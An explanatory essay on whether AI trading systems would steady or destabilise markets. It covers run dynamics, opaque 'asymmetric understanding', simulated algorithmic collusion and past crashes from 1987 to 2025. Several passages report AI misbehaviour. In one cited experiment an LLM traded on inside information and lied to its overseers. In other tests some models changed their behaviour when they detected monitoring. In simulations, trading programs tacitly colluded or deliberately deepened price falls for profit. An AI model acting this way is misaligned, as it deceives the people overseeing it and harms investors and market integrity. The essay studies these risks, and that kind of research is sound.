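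Funds that don't borrow have a similar problem if their investors can withdraw money, because investors who see a loss can't tell a good purchase from a mistake and ask for their cash. MFA's members may have some protection. In a later letter to Congress, MFA said that its members' funds borrow little compared with large banks and match the terms on which they raise money to the assets they hold. A fund whose investors have agreed to wait can buy in a crash and hold on through further losses. But some hedge funds sold British government bonds as they unwound positions after the Iran war began, so not every fund can be counted on to buy.

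In a flash crash, traders usually lack the time and nerve to buy, even though lenders and investors may not have asked them for money yet. A trader who sees a share fall 15% in four minutes has to decide whether the market has malfunctioned or someone knows something terrible about the company. Buying is very profitable if the market has malfunctioned, but ruinous if the bad news is real. It is sensible for each trader to wait ten minutes to find out, but there are few bids while they all wait.

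AI could help by checking within seconds whether there is any real news, but it could also reduce the number of people who know what a company is worth. Foucault said on the Atlanta panel that quick trading on rough information makes slow, careful research less profitable. With two colleagues, he found that American stock analysts had become better at forecasting company earnings over the short term but worse at forecasting them several years ahead, which they connect with the spread of alternative data. An investor who buys during a crash needs a view of the company's long-term value, for which a precise forecast of next quarter's earnings is a poor substitute.

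### Why calm machines might still sell together

People sell in a panic partly out of fear and partly because they see others selling. AI might be steadier, since a program has no savings to worry about and no boss to face. There is some experimental support for this idea. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2026), found that AI agents followed the crowd less than human professionals had in a similar experiment.

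If AI traders are less prone to panic, they should be less prone to herding in the strict sense of copying other traders. That would remove one cause of crashes, but not the one Adrian describes, because many AI systems can react at once without fear or copying.

In Kedrosky's other experiment, his team gave LLMs seven thinly disguised versions of financial crises from the past century. The models were generally relaxed about serious trouble and overreacted when little was happening. Kedrosky presented the work as exploratory and gave no figures. If trading systems behaved the same way, they might well sell less than people in a real crisis. But a flash crash can start with something trivial, so a shared tendency to overreact to trivial news would be especially dangerous in a group of fast traders.

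The owners of these systems can panic too. Robin Lumsdaine, the economist who chaired the Atlanta panel, said research shows that people abandon a machine after an error much more quickly than they abandon a person. An AI system that buys in a falling market will often look wrong for a few minutes or days, and its owner may switch it off just when its buying would help steady prices.

### What decades of automated trading have taught

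Traders have used fast programs for decades, and Adrian acknowledged in Sintra that models already drive much of the trading in shares, currencies and the newest government bonds. He said circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading after sharp moves, and kill switches, which shut off a firm's programs, had helped contain stress in those markets. Cowen said in 2023 that share prices had been fairly calm in recent years despite all the quantitative trading on Wall Street.

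MFA argues in its 2024 letter that existing rules already cover AI. For example, an SEC rule requires brokers to have risk controls between their clients and the exchange. Another American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed detailed rules for automated trading and withdrew them in 2020. MFA takes this as a lesson in how hard it is to regulate one technology. It also says that a human is always involved and that AI is only one of many things an investment manager considers.

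The record shows that speed alone need not ruin a market. It is less reassuring about many systems reacting at once, because a broker's controls can stop an order that is too large or obviously mistaken, but not a rush of reasonable ones. Years that were calm on average are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. If humans still make most of the important decisions, as MFA says, recent years have not tested AI systems trading on their own. Tatsat said in May that AI agents had improved greatly within months, and he expected firms to use them in more and more of their work.

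### What this view needs to show

People who expect AI to steady markets need evidence that AI systems make different decisions under stress. Differences in data, goals and model design are encouraging, but the evidence must show that on a bad day some systems buy within the same few minutes that others sell. Proponents also need to show that enough buyers would remain with cash, permission to spend it and the confidence to act before they know why the price has fallen. Even rather similar AI systems might do little harm if there are plenty of such buyers, but the systems' decisions need to vary a great deal if there are few.

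The claim that AI will change little needs less proof than the claim that it will steady markets. Its supporters need to show only that AI systems differ from one another about as much as the people and older algorithms they replace, and that about as many buyers remain in the market when prices fall.

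## The case that strategic and opaque AI is the larger danger

Adrian and his critics mostly discuss how AI systems will respond to news, but some economists worry more about how the systems will respond to each other. A trading system that predicts what its competitors will do may sell for reasons that appear nowhere in the news, and outside observers may be unable to work out why.

### Why a sound bank might run

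Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada start with the choice a bank faces when a shock hits. It can stay, by doing nothing or buying what others are selling in a panic, or it can run, by selling risky assets and withdrawing its lending. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they say that the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last faces bankruptcy, so each bank's choice depends heavily on what it expects the others to do.

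Suppose a bank holds assets that will be worth $100 million if the market stays calm. The table gives invented figures for what the bank ends up with.

| | Other banks stay | Other banks run |
|---|---|---|
| This bank stays | $100 million | $70 million |
| This bank runs | $95 million | $85 million |

If the bank expects the others to stay, it should stay too and keep its $100 million. If it expects them to run, it should run too, because it would keep $85 million instead of $70 million. A calm market and a run can therefore both sustain themselves, so the same banks with the same assets could end up in either.

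Let p be the bank's estimate of the chance that the others will run. Staying is better when

100(1 − p) + 70p > 95(1 − p) + 85p,

which is true when p is below 0.25. A bank that sees a 30% chance of a run should sell, although it thinks a run is unlikely and has no doubts about its assets.

The $85 million is an average over all the banks that run. Suppose the fastest get $92 million and the slowest get $78 million. A fast bank should run once p passes about 19%, and a slow one only once it passes about 38%. So a bank that buys a faster system has reason to run sooner, and competitors that know about the purchase have to raise their own estimates of p.

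Speed also has an opposite effect, which this calculation omits. A bank that can sell everything in two seconds can wait for better evidence instead of acting on a rumour, as it would have to if selling took two days. But waiting is safe only if other banks can't sell just as fast.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to make this choice very quickly. If the systems decide to stay, they buy what is cheap and the shock fades, so the authorities don't need to intervene. If they decide to run, each tries to get out first, and a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect the systems to learn from watching one another, which would connect competing firms in ways that nobody notices until a shock arrives.

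An earlier paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), traces the danger to AI's "very strength and efficiency". A system that is better at finding the best move for its owner is also better at working out when to leave, so improving the software would not fix the problem as it might fix a coding error. The paper also casts doubt on human oversight as a solution, because people can't follow decisions made at machine speed and firms that remove the human will tend to beat firms that don't.

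If they are right, AI will make markets calmer most of the time but make the worst days more severe. Suppose prices used to move by 1% on 249 trading days of the year and by 10% on the remaining day. With AI, they move by 0.5% on the ordinary days and by 15% on the worst one. The standard deviation of daily moves falls from about 1.2% to 1.1%. A central bank that watched only this number would conclude that AI had made the market safer.

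This also makes the theory hard to test. A run of calm years is equally consistent with the theory and with the view that AI steadies markets, and only a severe shock would distinguish the two.

The reasoning about when to run is ordinary game theory, which economists have applied to bank runs since the 1980s, and it holds for human bankers too. Danielsson and Uthemann add a forecast about speed, but they offer no measurements to support it. Some parts of a run can't speed up much, since a bank that has lent money until Friday can't demand it back on Tuesday, however fast its software is. Sales of shares and bonds have no such limit, so the forecast is most plausible in the markets that worry Adrian.

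### What "asymmetric understanding" means

Danielsson and Uthemann treat AI as a rational agent whose choices an economist can model. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton doubts that outsiders will always be able to model those choices. He explained why in his paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual gathering of central bankers.

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows something that the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that the gearbox is failing. The buyer doesn't, but does know what a gearbox is, and can hire a mechanic or insist on a guarantee. Brunnermeier uses "asymmetric understanding" for a deeper problem, in which one side can reliably predict how the other will respond to new situations, while the other's best picture of it is systematically wrong. More facts would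 not help the weaker side, because it lacks the concepts to make sense of them.

His main example is a 2016 match of the board game Go between the AI system AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, though they could see the whole board and knew all the rules. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. The asymmetry disappeared once people worked out why, so it lasts only while nobody can explain the machine's reasons in human terms. A merely erratic program doesn't create this asymmetry, however baffling it is, because it doesn't understand its opponents either.

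AI might gain this advantage in markets because LLMs learn from an enormous record of human writing, including central banks' speeches and minutes, while people have no comparable record of the models to learn from. Asking a model for its reasons helps only partly, since its explanation may not match the computation behind its decision, or may be false. In one experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, researchers told an LLM to maximise profits and obey securities law, but it traded on inside information and then lied about this to its overseers.

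A system can also be dangerously opaque without being cunning. Brunnermeier imagines one trained on data from decades of falling interest rates to earn good returns for the risk it takes. Holding long-term bonds pays off throughout its training, so that may become its real goal. Nothing looks wrong until rates rise and the system, still competently pursuing that goal, loses money.

### Why prices and central bank signals could become harder to read

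People can learn from a price only if they know roughly how traders turn information into trades. Suppose that investors who learn of a coming 10% fall in a company's profits usually sell until its shares have dropped by 4%. An outsider who sees a 4% drop can then infer the bad news. But if AI systems do most of the selling and nobody knows their rules, the outsider learns much less from the same drop, because it might come from bad news, from one system's guess about another, or from a quirk of training.

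This could keep bargain hunters out of a flash crash for longer. They already tend to wait until they know why a price has fallen, and Brunnermeier expects human traders to hold back more when AI systems are behind the move. If the selling has no reason that a person could find, traders take longer to check and are left less sure why the price fell.

Central banks also learn from market prices. Suppose a central bank hints that it will raise interest rates, and the yield on two-year government bonds rises by 0.3 percentage points. Officials want to know whether investors have learned something new about inflation or are only reacting to the hint. If they know from experience that such a hint raises the yield by about 0.2 points, they can treat the other 0.1 as new information. If AI systems respond to hints in ways that nobody can model, officials can't separate the two effects and may mistake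 a reaction to their own hint for new information.

The central bank's signals to investors become less dependable for the same reason. It can raise long-term borrowing costs just by talking, if it knows roughly how investors will interpret what it says. Brunnermeier thinks that a message meant to reassure people might give machines something to exploit. Central banks have also stayed deliberately vague about when they would rescue a market, to discourage reckless bets. An AI system might infer the unwritten rule from their past behaviour. Large investors could then arrange their positions so that the central bank has little choice but to help them, and the bank might not realise what they had done until afterwards.

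All of this is conjecture about future systems, as Brunnermeier acknowledges. He calls the scenario a tail risk, thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its dangers, and says his central concept still needs a formal model. He would also like researchers to measure the gap between what AI understands and what society understands, so that people can track it rather than just assert that it exists.

Go is a favourable example for his case, because its rules never change and AlphaGo could practise against itself as often as its developers liked. Human traders also know things that aren't in any model's data. At the Sintra forum where Adrian spoke, the Wharton finance professor Itay Goldstein said that preliminary theoretical work suggests humans may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases (Goldstein 2026).

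### How trading programs learned to act like a cartel

Goldstein's main evidence comes from simulated markets, where he and two colleagues let self-taught trading programs try to make money. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that the programs came to trade much as a cartel would, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

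Speculators in this market would trade less as a cartel than as competitors. Suppose two speculators learn that an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every million shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each maximises its own profit, each buys 4 million shares. The price rises by $8, which leaves $4 of profit on every share, or $16 million apiece. If each bought only 3 million, the price would rise by $6 and they would make $18 million apiece. But cartels normally break up because each member is tempted to cheat. If one speculator buys 3 million shares, the other does best by buying 4.5 million, which earns it $20.25 million and leaves its partner with $13.5 million.

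In the simulation, a new asset trades in every period, and two programs know its true value. One group of other traders buys and sells at random. Another group ignores news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price.

Each program uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, where a situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade it updates one score:

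new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation).

Dou and colleagues set α, the weight on the latest experience, at 0.01. They set ρ, the weight on profit one period ahead relative to profit now, at 0.95. At first the program mostly picks order sizes at random, and over time it increasingly picks the size with the highest score. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions and ended a session only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

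When there was little random trading, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. The 10% figure is the better guide to the size of the effect, because in the example above even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competitors do, and three-quarters of that is a little over 9%.

The programs achieved this by using the price to monitor each other. When there is little random trading and many investors trade against unusual prices, a large price move is a sign that one program has placed an oversized order for a quick profit. Both programs traded cautiously while price moves were moderate and aggressively after a large one, so an oversized order lost more in later profits than it gained immediately.

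To test this explanation, the researchers added an unexpected order to the market in a single period. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade provoked no reaction on average. Orders of about 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all provoked a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the cooperation depended on the price.

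Heavy random trading makes the price too noisy for the programs to use it to keep competitors in line, but they still ended up avoiding large orders because of a flaw in how they learn. Now and then a large order coincides with bad luck and loses a lot of money. The program gives that order size a very low score and stops using it, so the score is never corrected. A lucky large order gets too high a score, but the program keeps using that size and eventually corrects the score. Over time both programs give up large orders, and each profits from the other's smaller trades. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the use of prices to keep competitors in line "artificial intelligence".

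Brown (2025) objected in a Bloomberg column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, to the researchers' use of the word "collusion", which he counted 322 times, with its variants, in 44 pages. He asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues define the word by behaviour, so that speculators collude if they earn more than competition would allow and each could gain briefly at the others' expense by deviating. They accept that artificial stupidity might not count as collusion under the stricter definition some earlier researchers used. The choice of word matters for antitrust law, but whatever the programs' behaviour is called, it made the market less liquid and prices less informative.

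The paper's proofs are about idealised traders. They show that speculators can't use prices to sustain a cartel when random trading is heavy or when too few investors trade against unusual prices, and that a learning flaw could sustain one under any conditions in the model. Q-learning programs did end up in these arrangements in simulations, but Dou and colleagues say no general proof exists for systems this complicated.

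Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that such experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because AI agents don't distinguish between a laboratory and a market. This is true of a table of scores but less safe to assume of LLMs, since Brunnermeier cites tests in which some models changed their behaviour when they detected signs of monitoring.

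The training also differs from what a real firm would do. At one trade a second, 50 billion periods would take nearly 1,600 years. A firm can run them much faster in a simulator, but the experiment's two programs learned by trading against each other, while rival hedge funds would presumably train theirs separately.

Even if the result carries over, it bears on crashes only indirectly. Programs that hold back on bad news sell less at first, which would soften a sudden fall. The danger is that a less liquid market would suffer more from a crash that something else had started.

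### Programs that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by the same team, is more directly about crashes. Its trading programs can plan, meaning they predict how a trade now will change the market later. The paper's market also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who bet against prices that look wrong but have limited means to do so.

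The planning programs learned to exploit the positive-feedback investors. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose bad news cuts the value of a share from $100 to $96. The programs sell borrowed shares together until the price reaches $94, and receive about $97 a share on average. Positive-feedback investors see the fall and sell too, which pushes the price down to $90. The programs then buy back the same number of shares, which lifts the price to $96 and costs them about $93 a share. They make about $4 a share, at the expense of investors who sold a $96 share for as little as $90. A chart of these prices would look like a flash crash, with a deep fall on modest news and then a quick recovery. The scheme also works in reverse, with a bubble after good news and a sudden drop when the programs sell.

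Such a scheme is harder to sustain than the simpler cartel. When the price is $90, each program gains by buying back before the others, since the first shares cost $90 and the last cost $96. A program that defects early is also hard to punish, because the price may then never move far enough to reveal the defection. In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the rule that large price moves trigger aggressive trading. Goldstein says the simpler Q-learning programs behaved differently.

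The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed decades ago that rational speculators may amplify the trades of positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) contains a theorem that extends their result to AI agents that learn. The theorem applies to markets where a formula sets the price, which is common in cryptocurrency trading but not on stock exchanges.

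Dou, Goldstein and Ji also show mathematically when idealised speculators could sustain the scheme. The evidence that AI programs find it by themselves comes from simulations, in which the programs converge on it when positive-feedback trading is strong. No one knows whether any program has done this in a real market. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

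### Would more varied AI help?

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that the variety Adrian hopes AI could bring would help a market absorb shocks. But the banks in the example did not need to use the same model. Each bank ran because it expected the others to run. A hundred banks with a hundred different models could do the same if each model predicted that the other banks were about to leave. The correlation between their orders would jump because the banks were anticipating each other, and a supervisor who had counted the models beforehand would have been wrongly reassured.

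Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that much variety would survive, for largely the same reasons as the Bank of England's committee. They expect firms to end up sharing a view of risk, which could lead even a pension fund and a hedge fund to make similar decisions. If so, differences in investors' goals would protect the market less than the optimists suppose.

Brunnermeier argues that variety among AI systems makes a market harder to understand, because dissimilar and opaque systems have no typical member to study. But he also suggests requiring a mix of designs, because similar systems may collude more easily. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, collusion also weakened when there were more speculators, even though they all used Q-learning. More competitors might therefore reduce collusion even without more varied technology.

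On most other points, these economists add to Adrian's warning without contradicting it. The crash he describes can happen only if many systems receive the same information at once. The run that Danielsson and Uthemann describe could start from a suspicion about what other firms will do, and the planning programs deepen a fall on purpose because they profit from it.

Trading records could help investigators tell these causes apart after a crash. If the systems were all reacting to one headline, their sales would start within seconds of it. If they were trying to sell before one another, the selling might start without a headline. Speculators exploiting positive-feedback investors would sell early and buy back near the bottom. However, a market maker trying only to limit its losses might trade in the same pattern. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to understand why the system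 traded as it did.

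## Whether past sudden crashes came from errors or common reactions

There is little evidence that coding errors caused many of the past flash crashes, although Adrian implies that they did by contrasting such errors with parallel reactions. In the crashes of 1987 and 2010, the programs that did much of the selling worked as their owners intended. The best-known coding error mainly hurt the firm that made it.

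### Knight Capital's faulty software, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs began placing orders that no customer had asked for. In 45 minutes it traded 397 million shares in 154 companies, and Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

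When Knight installed new software on its eight servers, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code broke a customer's order into smaller ones, and it should have stopped once the small trades added up to the full order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, and had not retested the old code. When the eighth server ran the old code, it sent orders without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which set the old code running on those too. The 212 customer orders produced about 4 million trades.

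In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, it said the incident had "disrupted the markets". But the error didn't push all prices in the same direction. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, and in 74 others it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its net purchases were about $350 million, a very small amount for the American market as a whole. The disruption ended when Knight stopped sending the orders.

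### Citigroup's mistaken order, May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares made a typing mistake and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, the FCA found. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges, 24 times what the trader had intended, before the trader cancelled the order, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024).

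Citigroup's error moved whole markets, unlike Knight's. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%, and other European indices fell by less, before prices recovered most of the loss. It was a public holiday in Britain, so fewer traders than usual were at work. Steve Smart, an FCA director, said that Citigroup's failings had "risked creating a disorderly market", according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA fine Citigroup £61m*. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the firm had broken its rule on algorithmic trading, among others.

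Citigroup's mistake probably did more damage to the market than Knight's because all of Citigroup's unwanted orders were sales. Other traders could see prices falling across Europe but didn't know that a typing mistake was the cause, so they had good reason to sell or withdraw their bids. An error can therefore start a crash that common reactions make much worse, so both of Adrian's causes may be present on the same day.

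The Citigroup case was also not a coding error, since the algorithm sold what it had received, as its designers intended. A stricter limit on order size would have prevented the sales, but better testing of the algorithm would not have.

### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, bringing its loss over four trading days to 31%. American shares lost about $1 trillion over those four days. This was slower than a flash crash, but it is the clearest early case of many investors selling because their computers followed similar rules.

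Pension funds and others used a strategy called portfolio insurance to limit their losses. A computer model worked out how much of a fund to keep in shares at each level of the market, and the amount went down as prices fell. Suppose a fund has $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. After a 5% fall, its shares are worth $76 million. The model might put the new amount at $66 million, so the fund sells $10 million of shares. A fund that keeps a fixed 60% of its money in shares would buy after the same fall.

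Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. Their sales pushed the price of the futures below the value of the shares. Traders called index arbitrageurs then bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

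*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) traces the first falls to two pieces of news on the Wednesday before the crash. The American trade deficit was larger than expected, which raised fears of higher interest rates, and a committee in Congress had proposed ending tax benefits that encouraged takeovers. By Friday evening, portfolio insurers had sold less than their models indicated they should. Some other institutions guessed that more sales were coming and sold first, much as Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to do.

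On Monday the selling was so heavy that many shares did not start trading on time. At 10 a.m., 95 of the companies in the S&P 500, which made up 30% of the index's value, had still not opened. The published index used their old prices, so it was too high. Index arbitrageurs sold shares based on these figures, then found they had received much less than they expected. Soon after 1 p.m., traders heard that the chairman of the SEC had mentioned a possible halt in trading. Some sold at once because they feared a halt would leave them unable to sell.

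The selling came from surprisingly few firms. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, found that three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on the Monday, and that three insurers sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in the futures market. Each insurer's strategy depended on selling quickly in a falling market. One insurer might have managed this alone, but the task force concluded that the market's apparent liquidity was an illusion once "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once".

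Buyers with cash took more than a day to arrive. Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. Shares rose at the opening, then fell. They rose again around midday after the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in futures, and fell when that trading resumed. According to Carlson, the lasting recovery came later that afternoon, when enough companies had announced that they would buy back their own shares.

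### Whether portfolio insurers sold enough to cause the crash

People who studied the 1987 crash disagreed about how much portfolio insurance was to blame. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, described the "cascade theory" as perhaps the most widely held view. In this theory, portfolio insurance and index arbitrage triggered each other and turned a moderate fall into a crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (1988), the American regulator of futures markets, had rejected this theory. It argued that such selling could explain at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment followed from a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth.

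Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that portfolio insurers had sold only 0.2% of the market's total value on Monday, 19 October 1987. They asked how sales that small could make prices fall by 20%, when the usual assumption is that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by no more than 1%.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that this assumption fails for the market as a whole. They estimated the price impact of about 400,000 orders from institutions that were moving portfolios, and scaled the results up from single companies to the whole market. Their model predicts that the portfolio insurers' sales would lower prices by about 17%, but the actual fall was 32%. If the model is right, selling by a common rule could account for around half of the crash, and the rest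 would have to come from causes such as the news, other investors' sales and the breakdown of trading systems. Kyle had worked for the presidential task force, so he was no more an outsider to the dispute than Leland and Rubinstein, who took the other side.

Rick Bookstaber, who was at the centre of the 1987 crash, puts much of the blame on a mismatch in speed. In *The Crash of 1987* (2017), he writes that sellers could trade futures in Chicago much faster than the New York market could find buyers for shares. He thought markets had a similar structure 30 years later.

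### The losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules lost large sums within a few days, although the market as a whole did not crash. These funds bought shares that their models ranked as cheap and sold borrowed shares that the models ranked as expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on the funds.

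The usual explanation is that at least one large fund closed its positions, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. It sold the shares it had ranked as cheap and bought back those it had ranked as expensive. Other funds had ranked shares similarly, so they lost money on both groups and began closing their own positions, which made the losses worse. Prices started to recover by the end of the week.

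This explanation is inferred from the pattern of prices and losses. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study because nobody had published data on how much the funds sold. If the explanation is right, though, August 2007 is a good example of the problem that most concerned the Bank of England's committee. Firms that built their models separately had ended up with the same holdings, and each could discover this only when another firm sold. A supervisor who watched only the main share indices would have noticed little, because the funds' purchases offset their sales.

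### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010, which made "flash crash" a common term, started with a large but legitimate sale. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main steps of the official account.

By the afternoon of 6 May, prices were already swinging widely and bids were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. Press reports later identified the seller as Waddell & Reed.

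The company set its algorithm to target sales equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale would finish. If 30,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the target for the next would be 2,700. If traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, the target would rise to 5,400, even if no new investor had arrived to buy them.

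At first, high-frequency traders and other buyers bought the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought them while selling shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, bids remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

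Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover, because their market makers had pulled back and falling prices triggered ordinary investors' standing instructions to sell. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal.

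In this account, the mutual fund's algorithm correctly followed a reckless instruction, and no program malfunctioned. The initial selling came from one company, not from many systems reacting to the same news. The common reaction came afterwards, when many traders and programs withdrew in response to the same violent price moves.

### The argument over what happened in 2010

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved abnormally, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three days before. This relationship did change among slower market makers. The two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000.

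This suggests that fast programs could contribute to a crash just by keeping to their usual limits. The finding supports the official account but isn't independent of it, because the regulators' staff drew on an early version of the same research.

In 2015 the American government accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of helping to cause the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about how many people want to buy or sell. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same title, examined every order in the E-mini's order book to the millisecond. They found large numbers of sell orders at prices far from the market price, which fits the accusation, but these orders had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that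 a large sale in an already nervous market could explain it. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing later in 2016, but his plea did not establish what effect the spoofing had.

Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the data that traders were receiving. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund started to arrive late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery started almost immediately. The five-second halt had happened shortly before, so either event might have turned the market, or the halt might have helped to correct the data. The delays may also have been only a symptom of frantic trading. But if they caused programs to stop bidding, part of the crash was a common reaction to a common error, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of Adrian's contrast. Aldrich and colleagues called these findings preliminary.

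Other researchers stress that American shares trade in many places at once. A third paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the mutual fund could sell only to the buyers in one market. Related research, described in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, found that the same shares began to trade at different prices in different places just before the crash, and that the first shares to do so were also the first to crash.

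Kyle and Obizhaeva's model also suggests that the size of the sale doesn't fully explain the fall. It predicts that selling 75,000 contracts would lower the price by about 0.6%, but the price fell by about 5%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the selling magnified its effect. Speed may also explain a sudden fall three days after the 1987 crash, when large sell orders, which the press attributed to George Soros, lowered futures prices by 22%, compared with the model's prediction of about 6%. The price recovered within minutes.

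The crash of 1929 supports the same conclusion. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares had to sell enough to lower prices by 46%, according to the model, but prices fell by only 25%. The selling was slower then, since lenders and others tried to spread it over several weeks. Kyle and Obizhaeva note that potential buyers had also kept cash ready for such a fall, so the slower selling may not fully explain why prices fell less.

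### False headlines in 2013 and 2025

The closest matches to Adrian's scenario are two days on which many traders received the same false news. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and reported explosions at the White House. American shares fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered just as quickly when it became clear that the report was false.

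Many people suspected programs that scan news and social media for alarming words. The speed of the fall fits this suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a person can also read a tweet and sell within seconds. Other programs would have sold because prices were falling. A price chart looks much the same in each case. To measure the role of automated news reading, investigators would need to match the first sales to particular firms and find out what prompted each sale.

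On 7 April 2025, while shares were falling steeply after President Trump announced new tariffs, a false headline circulated that the White House was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 swung from a large loss to a gain within minutes, then dropped back when the White House denied the report. Here, too, it is impossible to tell from the price moves alone how many buyers were people and how many were programs. LLMs that could read such a headline were widely available by then, so their involvement is more plausible than in 2013, but their availability doesn't show that they placed the orders.

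Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by more than 9%. The traders who bought on the false headline were therefore right that a pause would raise stock prices, and wrong only in believing the headline. A more capable AI system might avoid this mistake by checking the source before trading, but a firm that waits for confirmation will trade after competitors that don't.

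Both episodes ended quickly because somebody could show that the news was false, which would not be possible with true bad news. The 2025 episode also shows that shared signals can lead many traders to buy at once, and those who buy late may lose money when prices fall back.

### What would be new about AI

The table compares the main episodes.

| Episode | Size and speed | What started it | What spread it | What ended it |
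|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | Dow down 31% in four trading days | Economic and tax news | A common selling rule, and others selling ahead of it | Federal Reserve support and company buybacks |
| Statistical funds, August 2007 | Heavy losses over several days, but no general crash | Probably one or more funds closing positions | Similar holdings | Pressure to sell eased |
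| Flash crash, May 2010 | E-mini down about 5% in under four minutes | One very large sale | Arbitrage and the withdrawal of bids | A five-second halt, possibly helped by corrected data |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Some shares moved over 10% in 45 minutes | Coding error | Mainly Knight's own orders | Knight stopped its orders |
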